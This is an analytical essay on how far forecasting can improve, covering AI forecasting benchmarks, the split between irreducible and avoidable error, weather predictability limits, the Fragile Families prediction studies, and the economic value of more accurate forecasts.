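Numerical forecasting has a longer history of tests across domains. A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of series, such as electricity demand, road traffic and sales. It can then forecast a new series from its recent values without being trained on it, which is called zero-shot forecasting. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models learn patterns, like seasons and trends, that recur in many subjects. Most of these models can't read text, so they would miss an announcement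 that a power station is about to close.

Differences in scale are an obstacle, since hospital patients may be counted in dozens and electricity in thousands of megawatts. The usual remedy is to rescale each series by its own recent average and spread, but this doesn't remove differences in volatility. If a price has been close to 100 with a standard deviation of 2, a jump to 120 is a move of ten standard deviations, and a model trained on calmer series will give it almost no probability.

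In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a model around GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, then trained it on 55 datasets and tested it on seven others. They compared it with three existing foundation models (Chronos, Moirai and UniTS) and with UniTime, which had trained on 5% of the data from each target dataset. The table gives the average squared error on five of the seven test datasets.

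| Dataset | Qiu and colleagues | Chronos | Moirai | UniTS | UniTime (5% of target data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 1.015 | 1.422 | 1.236 | 1.358 | 1.358 |
| Solar power | 0.228 | 0.434 | 0.936 | 0.871 | 0.218 |
| Air quality | 0.612 | 0.808 | 0.668 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| NASDAQ shares | 0.735 | 0.873 | 1.067 | 1.120 | 1.122 |
| Road traffic | 0.256 | 0.686 | 0.243 | 1.303 | 0.419 |

Tests of this kind usually scale the data so that always predicting the long-run average gives an error of about 1. By that standard, some models' zero-shot forecasts worked well for solar power and traffic, but every model's forecasts failed for wind. Moirai, for example, did well on traffic and failed on wind. Wind is volatile and shares are hard for anyone to predict, so high errors there may reflect irreducible error rather than a failure of transfer. A good result can also be misleading if the model's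 training data included similar series. The table doesn't include the models' errors before training or an estimate of the irreducible error, so we can't calculate a transfer coefficient from it.

Another of their comparisons is closer to a direct test. They trained the same kind of model either on one dataset alone or on that dataset plus many others, then tested both versions on new data from the first dataset. The version with wider training did better in more than 70% of cases, so adding series from other subjects usually helped, even when the model already had data from the target dataset.

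Qiu and colleagues also tested whether training on text helps a model forecast numbers. Earlier researchers had found that removing the language model from several forecasting systems didn't make the forecasts worse. Qiu and colleagues argue that those tests were too small and mostly stayed within one dataset. In their main design, the version with GPT-2's original training beat both a version with random weights and a version with no language model on six of seven unseen datasets, but on only six of ten familiar ones. In a second design, the counts were five of seven and seven of ten. Training on text may help more when the series is unfamiliar, but these counts are small, and the models also received a written description of each dataset.

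Calibration may suffer more than accuracy when the data change. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks to estimate a language model's uncertainty about the next number from its internal activity. The networks worked on new kinds of series but were somewhat less well calibrated. Because the networks estimate what the language model would predict, not what will happen, the result is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

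Training in one domain is more likely to help in another when the two share causes. Aurora, a neural network from Microsoft, learned first from weather data, and its developers then adapted it to air pollution and ocean waves. Wind carries pollutants and raises waves, so a network that already predicts wind has less to learn about either. Measuring the benefit of the weather training requires comparing Aurora with an identical network trained only on the pollution or wave data. If Aurora is instead compared with the systems that agencies already use, some of its advantage could come from its size or design. The weather training should help most where pollution or wave records are short, because a network with enough of that data could learn about the wind from it.

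## How much avoidable error is left

A skill can transfer fully and still bring almost no gain if the target domain has very little avoidable error. Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.20 in the source domain, where the lowest achievable score is 0.10, and 0.21 in the target domain, where the lowest achievable score is 0.20. If training removes 40% of the avoidable error in both, the transfer coefficient is 1, but the score falls by 0.04 in the source domain and by only 0.004 in the target. On the assumptions that gave 400 questions for a drop of 0.01, distinguishing a drop of 0.004 from luck would take about 2,500 questions.

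### Chance, missing information and poor reasoning

Forecasts go wrong because of chance, missing information or poor reasoning. Chance matters when the outcome is still undetermined at the time of the forecast, so even someone who knew every relevant fact would be unsure. Information is missing when relevant facts exist but the forecaster doesn't have them. Poor reasoning is the misuse of facts the forecaster does have, and it includes both the bias and the noise of the BIN model.

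Let r be the probability that someone with all the facts would give, p the best probability that anyone could reach from the forecaster's own information, and q the probability that the forecaster states. Averaged over many questions,

Brier score = r(1 − r) + (r − p)² + (p − q)²

The terms on the right are the errors due to chance, missing information and poor reasoning, in that order. The first two make up the irreducible error, and the third is the avoidable error.

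For example, suppose outsiders try to predict whether a regulator will approve mergers. The regulator's staff privately favour half of the mergers, which each have a 90% chance of approval, and oppose the other half, which each have a 10% chance. The public evidence looks the same either way, so an outsider's best forecast is 50%. An optimist who always says 70% has an average Brier score of 0.29, of which 0.09 comes from chance, 0.16 from missing information and 0.04 from poor reasoning. Better reasoning would lower the score to 0.25, and finding out what the staff think could lower it to 0.09.

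A better predictor that works from a fixed set of documents can therefore reduce only the error from poor reasoning. One that also runs its own searches can fill in some of the missing information, which lowers the minimum error it can reach. Neither can reduce the error from chance, except by waiting until more has happened.

The line between chance and missing information isn't sharp. Liberties' *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever* treats even a coin flip as missing information, because someone who knew everything about the flip could predict how the coin would land. In practice, nobody can measure a flip precisely enough before the coin lands, so forecasters count it as chance. Wars and elections may also depend on many details that nobody can measure in time.

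### The case that people are near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, believe there is little avoidable error left in political forecasting. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI surpasses people by a wide margin only in tasks where human limitations matter a great deal, such as chess, which rewards fast calculation. They expect many other tasks to have a high irreducible error, which people are already close to reaching. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

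Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this prediction is hard to make precise, because it's unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. The allowance could be large, since lower noise, which in the BIN model includes less overconfidence, accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals. If the allowance covers all such errors, an AI system could beat people by a clear margin without refuting the prediction.

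The best-known measurements on this side of the debate are older. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting markets with very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. The simplest football model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. A slightly better one also used each team's share of wins in its last 16 games:

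chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share − visitors' share) ÷ 2

If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors had won 6 of their last 16, the model would give the home team a 77% chance of winning. For films, the simplest model predicted that every film would take the average opening-weekend amount of $8.1 million. The better model used the number of cinema screens and web searches for each film.

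The table shows the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. The football errors are in points of the final score difference, and the film errors are on a logarithmic scale.

| | Simplest model | Better model | Market | Squared error removed by better model | Squared error removed by market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 11% | 16% |
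| Films | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 87% | 88% |

Goel and colleagues found that the market's error was 3% lower than the better model's for football and 6% lower for films. For baseball, the errors were the same to two decimal places. A free contest in which football fans stated probabilities had an error within 1% of the betting market's. They concluded that two or three facts provide nearly all the predictive power in these domains, and that prediction in general may be severely limited.

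The last two columns show that the market's small advantage could have different causes in the two domains. In football, no forecast removed much of the error, perhaps because most of it is chance. In films, a forecast based on two easily available numbers removed almost as much error as the best forecast did. Neither result shows how much error is unavoidable, because the markets and the models may have missed the same information. Goel and colleagues tested whether the football market had overlooked information by adding the teams' identities to its forecast, and found no improvement. This rules out one simple mistake, but a much better forecaster might find subtler ones.

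Daniel Reeves, one of the co-authors, still holds this view. His July 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, compares most forecasting questions to predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters over the next couple of years. But he rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's broader lesson. He thinks AI will far surpass people at most things and that forecasting is the exception, so a plateau there would be as little evidence about AI in general as a failure to beat people at a game of pure luck.

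### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether better methods could overcome a lack of predictability. It used a survey that, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), followed more than 4,000 US families for 15 years. The organisers gave 160 research teams the data from each child's birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. Three were numerical: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance and the family's material hardship. The others were whether the family had been evicted, whether a parent had lost a job, and whether a parent had taken part in job training. The organisers kept some families' outcomes secret and scored the predictions against them.

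*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports that the teams' best predictions weren't very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables chosen by an expert. The size of the error depended strongly on which family was being predicted and only weakly on the method used, so different methods failed on the same families. That would happen if the data lacked what mattered in those families' lives.

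Some of the outcomes were also rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports proportions of 6% for eviction, 21% for job loss and 23% for job training, and argues that these proportions make the results hard to compare. Someone who gave every family a 6% chance of eviction would have a Brier score of 0.056 without distinguishing between families.

Because six outcomes is a small sample, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and measured how much the selected model reduced squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The median reduction was 3%. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable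 outcomes included height (62%) and household income (53%).

The median gain over a single-variable regression was only one percentage point. Even where the gain was larger, simple models were enough. In predicting height, a regression on sex alone removed 33% of the error, while the selected model and a regression on sex and height at age nine each removed 62%.

These results are strong evidence that more elaborate methods add little when the data stay the same, but they don't show that the models were as accurate as the data allow. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the sample, about 2,100 families, which makes it hard even to pick the best model. The one-variable regression beat the selected model for 31% of the outcomes, so the selected models had some avoidable error. The researchers also didn't test newer methods, such as models already trained on many other tables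 of data.

Different data might help more than different methods. Cantrell and colleagues cite work by Sivak and others in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger set of government records, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used short childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their education and cognitive ability about as well as, or better than, genetic data or teachers' assessments did. But for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 families from a long-running study and concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

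The Challenge is weaker evidence about geopolitics. Its teams had to predict six years ahead from old survey answers, while a geopolitical forecaster usually looks a few months ahead and can follow the news. It is also not fully independent of the other evidence for a limit, since its many authors included Narayanan and Duncan Watts, a co-author of the 2010 study.

### Alexander's reply and his three anchors

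Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published in August 2026, he first argues that sport is a misleading model for geopolitics because leagues keep teams evenly matched. The markets in the 2010 study beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points, but this can't be a general limit, since Metaculus's professionals beat a constant 50% by 0.13, about three times as much.

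Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated their football analysis on games between a winning team and a losing team, and the markets still had only a small advantage over the better model. Alexander isn't convinced, because the gap between sport and geopolitics is large. He is right that the sports figure doesn't apply to geopolitics, but his comparison shows only how much error the professionals have removed. The error left in their score of about 0.12 could be mostly chance or mostly avoidable.

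He also argues that the 2010 gains only look small. In football, the step from the better model to the market was 0.4 points, half as large as the 0.8 points gained by knowing the two teams' records. (He calls these percentage points, but they are points of the final score.)

Alexander uses a scale based on Metaculus results to guess how accurate AI forecasters could become. GPT-4 scores 0, answering 50% to everything scores −20, and a perfect forecaster scores about 100. He places the best AI forecaster at 30, professionals at 35, and Samotsvety, a small team with an outstanding record, at 40 to 50. He then estimates what AI would score if its final lead over the best people were as large as some past advance. This gives three "anchors", or rough estimates of the highest score AI could reach.

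| Past advance | Alexander's ceiling | Ceiling if Samotsvety scores 40 |
|---|---|---|
| From a simple statistical model to a prediction market | 56 | 47 |
| From ordinary professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 45 |
| From the best human chess players to chess programs | 85 | 50 to 55 |

The last column recalculates Alexander's ceilings using the lower figure for Samotsvety, which a reviewer of his post thought more realistic. The higher figure, 50, comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement.

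If a forecaster's distance from 100 is roughly proportional to the Brier score, cutting Samotsvety's root mean squared error by 6% would raise its score from 50 to 100 − 50 × 0.94² ≈ 56, which is close to the market anchor. If Samotsvety's score is 40, the same cut would raise it to 47. The Samotsvety anchor adds the team's 15-point lead over the professionals to its score of 50, which gives a ceiling of 65. If the team scores 40, its lead is 5 points and the ceiling is 45.

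The chess anchor starts from the handicap that the best programs can now give top human players, about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and equates this with three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals. If that lead is 15 points, adding three times that, or 45, to a human score of 40 gives a ceiling of 85, though adding it to 50 would give 95. If the lead is 5, the ceiling falls to between 50 and 55. Changing this one uncertain number therefore brings all three ceilings to within 20 points of the professionals.

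Alexander acknowledges that these figures are rough. He guessed some of the scores with quick calculations that relied increasingly on AI, and he notes that the scale's logarithmic adjustment could, in theory, hide what he is trying to measure. He presents the anchors as a starting point for arguing about numbers.

The size of one advance doesn't show how much room is left for the next. Chess is a particularly awkward comparison. Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that a chess program can practise against itself millions of times, and he fairly answered that he was asking how close people are to perfect play, not how easily AI could reach it. But chess also has no dice or hidden pieces, so every mistake is a failure of reasoning. In politics, chance and missing information may account for most of people's error, even if they reason as far from perfectly there as they do in chess.

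Alexander translates his three ceilings into market prices. If a market gives 50% to an event that will happen, AI systems at those ceilings would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. These averages understate the advantage. A well-calibrated system with the 54% average could give 64% to half of all events the market puts at 50% and 36% to the other half, for a Brier score of 0.23 against the market's 0.25. With the 62% average, its forecasts would typically differ from the market price by about 24 points, and its score would be 0.19. The monetary value of such differences depends on how much anyone can bet.

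Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch and sells AI forecasts, also thinks there is a lot of room for improvement. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he says that human superforecasters tend to disagree with him and think their own work is close to optimal. He thinks they say this because human intelligence is the only kind we understand well, but he admits that nobody can prove either view yet.

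### Weather, where the limit can be measured

Meteorologists can run the same situation twice in a simulation, which political forecasters can't do. In 1961 Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Researchers now do this deliberately, starting two simulations from almost identical conditions and measuring how fast they separate. This shows how quickly forecasts would go wrong even if the model were perfect.

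If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/2) after t days. If the forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 32e, it stays useful for five doublings, or ten days. Halving the initial error, for example with better satellites, keeps the forecast useful for only two more days, and dividing it by ten adds 6.6 days.

Lorenz argued in 1969 that, contrary to this formula, better measurements can't extend forecasts without limit, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms and then spread to larger scales. Each halving of the initial error therefore adds less time than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, the total gain never exceeds four days, so a ten-day horizon never gets beyond 14. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues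 estimated in 2019 that a tenfold reduction in initial error would extend forecasts by up to five days, bringing the limit for day-to-day weather outside the tropics to about two weeks.

AI has improved forecasts within this horizon. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, beat the leading physics-based system on 97% of 1,320 measures covering forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since 2025, and reports improvements of up to 20% on some measures. If errors double every two days, a 20% lower error gives about 15 hours of extra warning. AI forecasts also take far less computing power to produce, so a weather service can run many more of them.

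Most AI weather models start from the same estimate of the current weather as physics-based systems, so their gains come mainly from better use of the same information. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one AI model, Pangu-Weather, didn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so AI models may be a poor tool for measuring how far ahead weather can be predicted.

The two-week limit on useful weather forecasts is the best-measured limit in forecasting, but it is still open to some dispute. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. They found useful skill beyond 30 days and concluded that the two-week limit may be too pessimistic. But they needed the later weather to find those starting conditions, and no forecaster has that information in advance. The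 same conditions helped Pangu-Weather, another AI model, much less, so some of the adjustment probably corrected GraphCast's own faults.

Reeves's comparison with next month's weather is therefore a useful illustration, but it isn't evidence about politics, because nobody has a simulation of politics good enough to measure how fast errors grow. Predictability also depends on the type of question. A month ahead, forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon, but they can say something about the month's average temperature, because ocean temperatures change slowly. Cantrell and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people's lives, where measures that combined several survey answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers. Many geopolitical questions also concern slow processes or fixed rules, while others depend on one person's decision on one day.

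### What future scores would show

AI systems now forecast about as well as Metaculus's professional forecasters. In July 2026 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that another year should give a good idea of whether AI will plateau at that level, and that two years should settle the question.

If he is right about how much room for improvement is left, AI systems should pull ahead of human teams, and their lead should grow with each generation of models. One season may not be enough to show this, since the spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Four seasons of that size would halve the margin to 1.8 points, enough to detect a steady lead of three points. A clear lead over market prices, which Dominus didn't find for any system on ForecastBench, would also support his view.

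A lead for the AI wouldn't settle the matter, because it might come only from better calibration, for which Narayanan and Kapoor may want to make an exception. Researchers could check by applying the usual statistical correction to the human team's forecasts, based on its past results. If the AI's lead disappears, their prediction holds in a weak form. If the lead remains even when the people have the same documents and tools, the AI must be getting more out of the evidence than they are. A small, stable lead would fit Reeves's expectation best.

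A plateau at the human level would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but only if models kept improving at other tasks. AI forecasters use the same news as people and learned much of their reasoning from human writing, so they could stall there for those reasons rather than because the remaining error is unavoidable. Giving some of them better information, such as private polls or satellite images, would help to separate these explanations. If their scores then improved, missing information would have caused the plateau, and more data could fix it.

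Another test, suggested by weather forecasting, is to compare how far ahead systems can predict with the same accuracy. If a new system is as accurate four months before an event as older ones were at two months, the older systems' four-month forecasts contained avoidable error. Researchers can establish this without knowing how much error is unavoidable.

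## What a gain in accuracy is worth to a decision-maker

A forecast has practical value only if someone makes a better decision because of it, so the value of a gain in accuracy depends on the decision as well as on the size of the gain. DragonGod's insurance model is a simple example.

An insurer can charge at most $100,000 for a policy that pays $1,000,000 if a certain event happens to the client. If the insurer is 90% confident that the event won't happen, its expected payout is $100,000 and its expected profit is zero. At 99% confidence, the expected payout is $10,000 and the expected profit is $90,000. At 99.9%, the expected profit is $99,000. The second nine therefore adds $90,000, the third $9,000 and the fourth $900, so each nine adds a tenth as much as the one before. DragonGod expected the same pattern in other kinds of bet.

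The model leaves out where the extra confidence comes from. If one applicant in ten will make a claim, better prediction can't make the insurer 99% sure that each applicant won't. It can only help the insurer turn away the risky ones. Suppose the insurer can sort applicants into those who are 99% certain not to claim and those who are 99% certain to claim. About 91% of applicants are in the safe group, and selling only to them earns an average of $81,700 per applicant, counting those turned away. Raising the certainty to 99.9% adds about $7,400, and raising it to 99.99% adds about another $740. Profits are slightly lower than in DragonGod's version, but the gains from better prediction shrink at almost the same rate.

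### The value of perfect information

The value of perfect information is the average result of a decision made with the outcome already known, minus the average result of the same decision made with present information. For the insurer who can turn applicants away, it is $90,000 per applicant. No forecast can be worth more than this, because full information gives a decision-maker the highest value available (Whitmeyer, 2024, *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*). The practical limit is usually lower, since even the best possible forecaster cannot eliminate all error.

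If the loss is proportional to the error rate, then

value of the forecast = value of perfect information − k × error rate

where k is the constant that converts the error rate into money. Each extra nine removes nine tenths of the remaining loss, so it must be worth a tenth as much as the previous one. Even if the loss isn't proportional to the error rate, the gains from extra nines on a single decision must shrink eventually, because together they can't exceed a fixed limit. But they don't have to shrink from the start.

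The same formula gives constant returns per percentage point. In DragonGod's original version, reducing the chance of a claim from 10% to 9% adds $10,000 per policy, and so does reducing it from 2% to 1%. The sharp decline in returns per added nine of accuracy matters economically if each nine takes about as much effort or computing power as the last, but DragonGod gave no evidence on whether it does.

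### Chains of steps

Extra nines can become more valuable when many steps must all succeed. If each step fails with probability e and the failures are independent, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The length that succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 ÷ e

when e is small. The table gives this length for several levels of accuracy, together with the chance of completing a plan of exactly 100 steps.

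| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% |

If a plan's value is proportional to its length, each nine is worth about ten times as much as the one before, the opposite of the insurance result. For a plan of fixed length, the gains rise and then fall. With 100 steps, the second nine adds 37 percentage points to the chance of completing the plan, the third adds 54, and the fourth adds about 9. Returns can keep growing only if there are always longer plans worth carrying out.

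The calculation also assumes that a single error ruins the whole chain. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that people would barely function if they misidentified everyday objects one time in ten. Another replied that picking up the wrong thing from a desk hardly matters, because the person can put it down and pick up the right one.

Extra accuracy is worth much less when errors can be caught and corrected along the way. Suppose someone checks the 100-step plan after every ten steps and repeats any block that contains an error. At 99% accuracy per step, each block succeeds 90% of the time, so the plan takes about 111 steps on average. At 99.9%, it takes about 101. The higher accuracy saves only about 9% of the work, whereas without checks it raised the chance of success from 37% to 90%. The large returns are therefore limited to tasks in which errors are hard to notice or impossible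 to undo.

### When a better forecast changes nothing

A gain in accuracy can also be worthless if it is too small to change a decision. Suppose a storm is approaching, and a shopkeeper can pay $3,000 to board up the windows and prevent $10,000 of damage. Boarding up is worthwhile if the storm has more than a 30% chance of hitting the shop. Storms like this one hit 20% of the time, so without a forecast the shopkeeper does nothing.

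The table shows what different well-calibrated forecasts would be worth. In every row but the last, the forecaster gives the two probabilities equally often.

| Possible forecasts | Brier score | Average value per storm |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 0.16 | $0 |
| 15% or 25% | 0.1575 | $0 |
| 10% or 30% | 0.15 | $0 |
| 5% or 35% | 0.1375 | $250 |
| 0% or 40% | 0.12 | $500 |
| 0% or 100% (perfect information) | 0 | $1,400 |

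A forecast of 25% is more informative than one of 20%, but the shopkeeper doesn't board up at either. A forecast of 40% is worth having, because boarding up costs $3,000 and would then prevent $4,000 of expected damage.

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero for someone who starts with none. If more information would be useful, its marginal value must then increase over some range, so people won't buy information in small quantities. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain and extend this result in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. According to *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions*, under slightly different conditions returns can increase again at each point where further information changes the chosen action.

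The original theorem requires that a little information changes beliefs only a little, and that the best action varies smoothly with the amount of information. Each condition rules out a case in which even the first bit of information is valuable. The first rules out a small chance of a decisive signal. A 1% chance of learning whether the storm will hit is worth 1% of the $1,400 value of knowing for certain, or $14. The second rules out an undecided decision-maker. If storms hit 30% of the time, the shopkeeper would be undecided, and the slightest hint would be useful.

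Whitmeyer shows how much this second exception matters. He measures information by how far it moves the decision-maker's beliefs on average. If the decision-maker gets the most useful information of a given amount, even a tiny amount has some value, and each equal addition is worth no more than the last. If the decision-maker gets the least useful information, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

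The shopkeeper's case shows the same contrast in Brier scores. A forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.16. One who says 10% or 30% scores 0.15, and so does one who knows the outcome one time in 16 and otherwise says 20%. Hearing 10% or 30% instead of 20% is worth nothing to the shopkeeper, but knowing the outcome one time in 16 is worth $87.50 per storm. So the Brier score alone isn't enough to work out what a gain in accuracy is worth to a particular person.

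It is more informative about a large group. Suppose many shops each face $10,000 of damage, and the cost of boarding up varies evenly from $0 to $10,000. If each owner boards up whenever the forecast makes it worthwhile, then

average loss from imperfect forecasts = ½ × Brier score × $10,000

Lowering the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15 is then worth an average of $50 per shop. If the improved forecasts are 10% or 30% instead of 20%, only shops that can board up for between $1,000 and $3,000 benefit, because the other owners would make the same decision anyway. More accuracy helps each person only when it moves a forecast across their threshold for acting, but these differences can average out across many people, making the total value roughly proportional to the reduction in error.

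### Judgement and action

The shopkeeper's 30% threshold came from the cost of boarding up and the size of the damage, neither of which is in the weather forecast. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish prediction from judgement, which means working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible outcome. They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, which makes the other things people need to use predictions well, including judgement and the ability to act, more valuable.

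Suppose the shopkeeper wrongly thinks a storm would do only $5,000 of damage. Boarding up would seem worthwhile only if the chance of a hit were above 60%, so a forecast of 40% would not change the decision and its $500 of value would be lost. With a perfect forecast, the mistake would do no harm, because even $5,000 of certain damage is worth preventing for $3,000. Better prediction can sometimes make up for poor judgement, but the shopkeeper still has to know that the damage would cost more than the boards.

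A forecast is also useless to someone who can't act on it. A shopkeeper gains nothing from an accurate storm forecast if he has no boards for his windows or hears it only ten minutes before the storm arrives. Much better sales forecasts may likewise do little for a company whose factory can't change how much it makes. That company would benefit more from improving its ability to adjust production than from another gain in accuracy.

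### What better weather forecasts are worth

Weather forecasts provide some of the best evidence of what accuracy is worth outside markets, because meteorologists record forecast errors and economists can compare them with deaths, damage and spending. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) compared day-ahead temperature forecasts with all recorded deaths in the continental US from 2005 to 2017. It estimated that halving the standard deviation of forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year.

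Shrader and colleagues found that forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, while forecasts that were too extreme didn't reduce them, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. More accurate forecasts don't automatically save lives, however. If people were simply safer the more precautions they took, forecasts that were too extreme would prevent deaths and forecasts that were too mild would cause them, so greater accuracy might leave the number of deaths unchanged.

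They also found that people act on the forecasts. On days with a forecast average temperature above 30°C, a forecast one degree higher led people to spend 40 minutes less on leisure and more time on work and housework, even though the actual temperature was the same. Household electricity use also rose slightly, perhaps because more people stayed at home.

The researchers used the standard figure of $9.5 million per life, which would make the lives saved worth $21 billion a year. But their estimate of what people would be willing to pay for the improvement was only $2.1 billion, because it allows for the cost of acting on forecasts. Counting only the benefits can therefore greatly overstate the value of accuracy.

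This estimate also illustrates diminishing returns. Shrader and colleagues assume that deaths increase with the square of the forecast error, so halving the error removes three quarters of the excess deaths. On that assumption, halving it again would save about 560 more lives a year, and perfect forecasts would save about 3,000 in total. Both figures depend heavily on the assumption, and the estimate of 2,200 has a standard error of about 600.

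Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied the 31 hurricanes that reached the continental US between 2005 and 2022. Counties forecast to have hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection before the storm than other counties. When the forecast underestimated the wind by 4 to 6 metres per second, damage per county was $47 million higher than with a nearly correct forecast, and when it underestimated the wind by 8 to 10 metres per second, damage was more than $220 million higher. These comparisons are between storms of similar actual strength, so the extra damage suggests that better warnings would have led to useful precautions.

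In their model, the value of a small reduction in the standard deviation of forecast errors is

2 × standard deviation × β

for each unit of the reduction, where β is the extra cost per unit of squared error. An improvement is therefore worth more when the remaining error is large. If β stays the same, reducing the standard deviation from 4 to 2 metres per second saves 12β, while reducing it from 2 to 1 saves only 3β.

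Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements in wind forecasts since 2007 have reduced the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The saving per hurricane is more than the US government's entire budget for weather forecasting in 2015. In an earlier draft, they put the saving since 2009 at 5%, or hundreds of millions of dollars per hurricane, and reported increasing returns to better information. The benefits of better hurricane forecasts seem large, but their exact size and whether returns increase as forecasts improve are much less certain.

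Both studies above infer the value of forecasts from past errors. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an experiment in 250 villages in Telangana, India. Randomly chosen villages were offered a forecast of the monsoon's start about 40 days in advance, others were offered insurance against a late monsoon, and a control group was offered neither.

That year's forecast was for an average monsoon. Farmers who had expected an early start learned that the season would be worse than they thought, and cultivated 22% less land than similar farmers in the control group. Farmers who had expected a late start learned that it would be better, and cultivated 21% more land and spent 31% more on farming. Those who had already expected an average monsoon changed nothing. The forecast may still have had value for them, because in another year it might have contradicted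 their expectations.

The insurance increased farm investment mainly among farmers who had expected an early monsoon, whereas the forecast led such farmers to cut back. Insurance reduces a farmer's losses in a bad season but doesn't help the farmer predict one.

Food consumption per person rose by 7% in the villages with the forecast, and a broader index of welfare rose slightly. The effect on profits was less clear. Farmers who cut back earned about 40% less from farming, though this estimate was imprecise, and those who expanded earned no more than similar farmers in the control group. Heavy floods in July, which the forecast didn't cover, may explain part of this. The experiment shows that a forecast can change decisions and probably improve people's lives. But because it compared having the forecast with not having it, it didn't measure how much a more accurate forecast would add.

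These values measure the benefit to forecast users, not what forecasters earn. Burlig and colleagues note that private companies tend to produce too little of this kind of information because it is a public good. A forecaster can't easily charge for a monsoon forecast that one farmer can pass on to the rest of the village.

### Easy questions and hard ones

A forecaster who gets better may improve on many decisions at once, which was the point of the item response theory reply to DragonGod. The returns to ability therefore don't have to follow the same pattern as the returns on any single question.

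Suppose there are six questions of increasing difficulty, and a certain gain in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer to each by ten.

| Question | Chance right before | Chance right after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 91% | 99% | 8 points |
| 3 | 50% | 91% | 41 points |
| 4 | 9% | 50% | 41 points |
| 5 | 1% | 9% | 8 points |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points |

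The gains add up to almost 100 percentage points, or about one more right answer. If the list of questions continues at the same spacing, the next gain in ability also adds about one right answer. It adds little on question 3, which is already answered correctly almost every time, but much more on question 5. If all the questions are equally valuable, total returns are therefore constant, even though the returns on each question eventually shrink.

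DragonGod replied that this didn't answer the question, which was whether returns to accuracy can stay constant. Constant returns would require a jump from 99% to 99.99% to be worth as much as a jump from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Showing that high accuracy is valuable, or that some jumps are worth a lot, isn't enough. A commenter answered that more of the value comes from how many things a forecaster can move from 1% to 99% on, because many more questions lie at the low end of predictability than at the high end.

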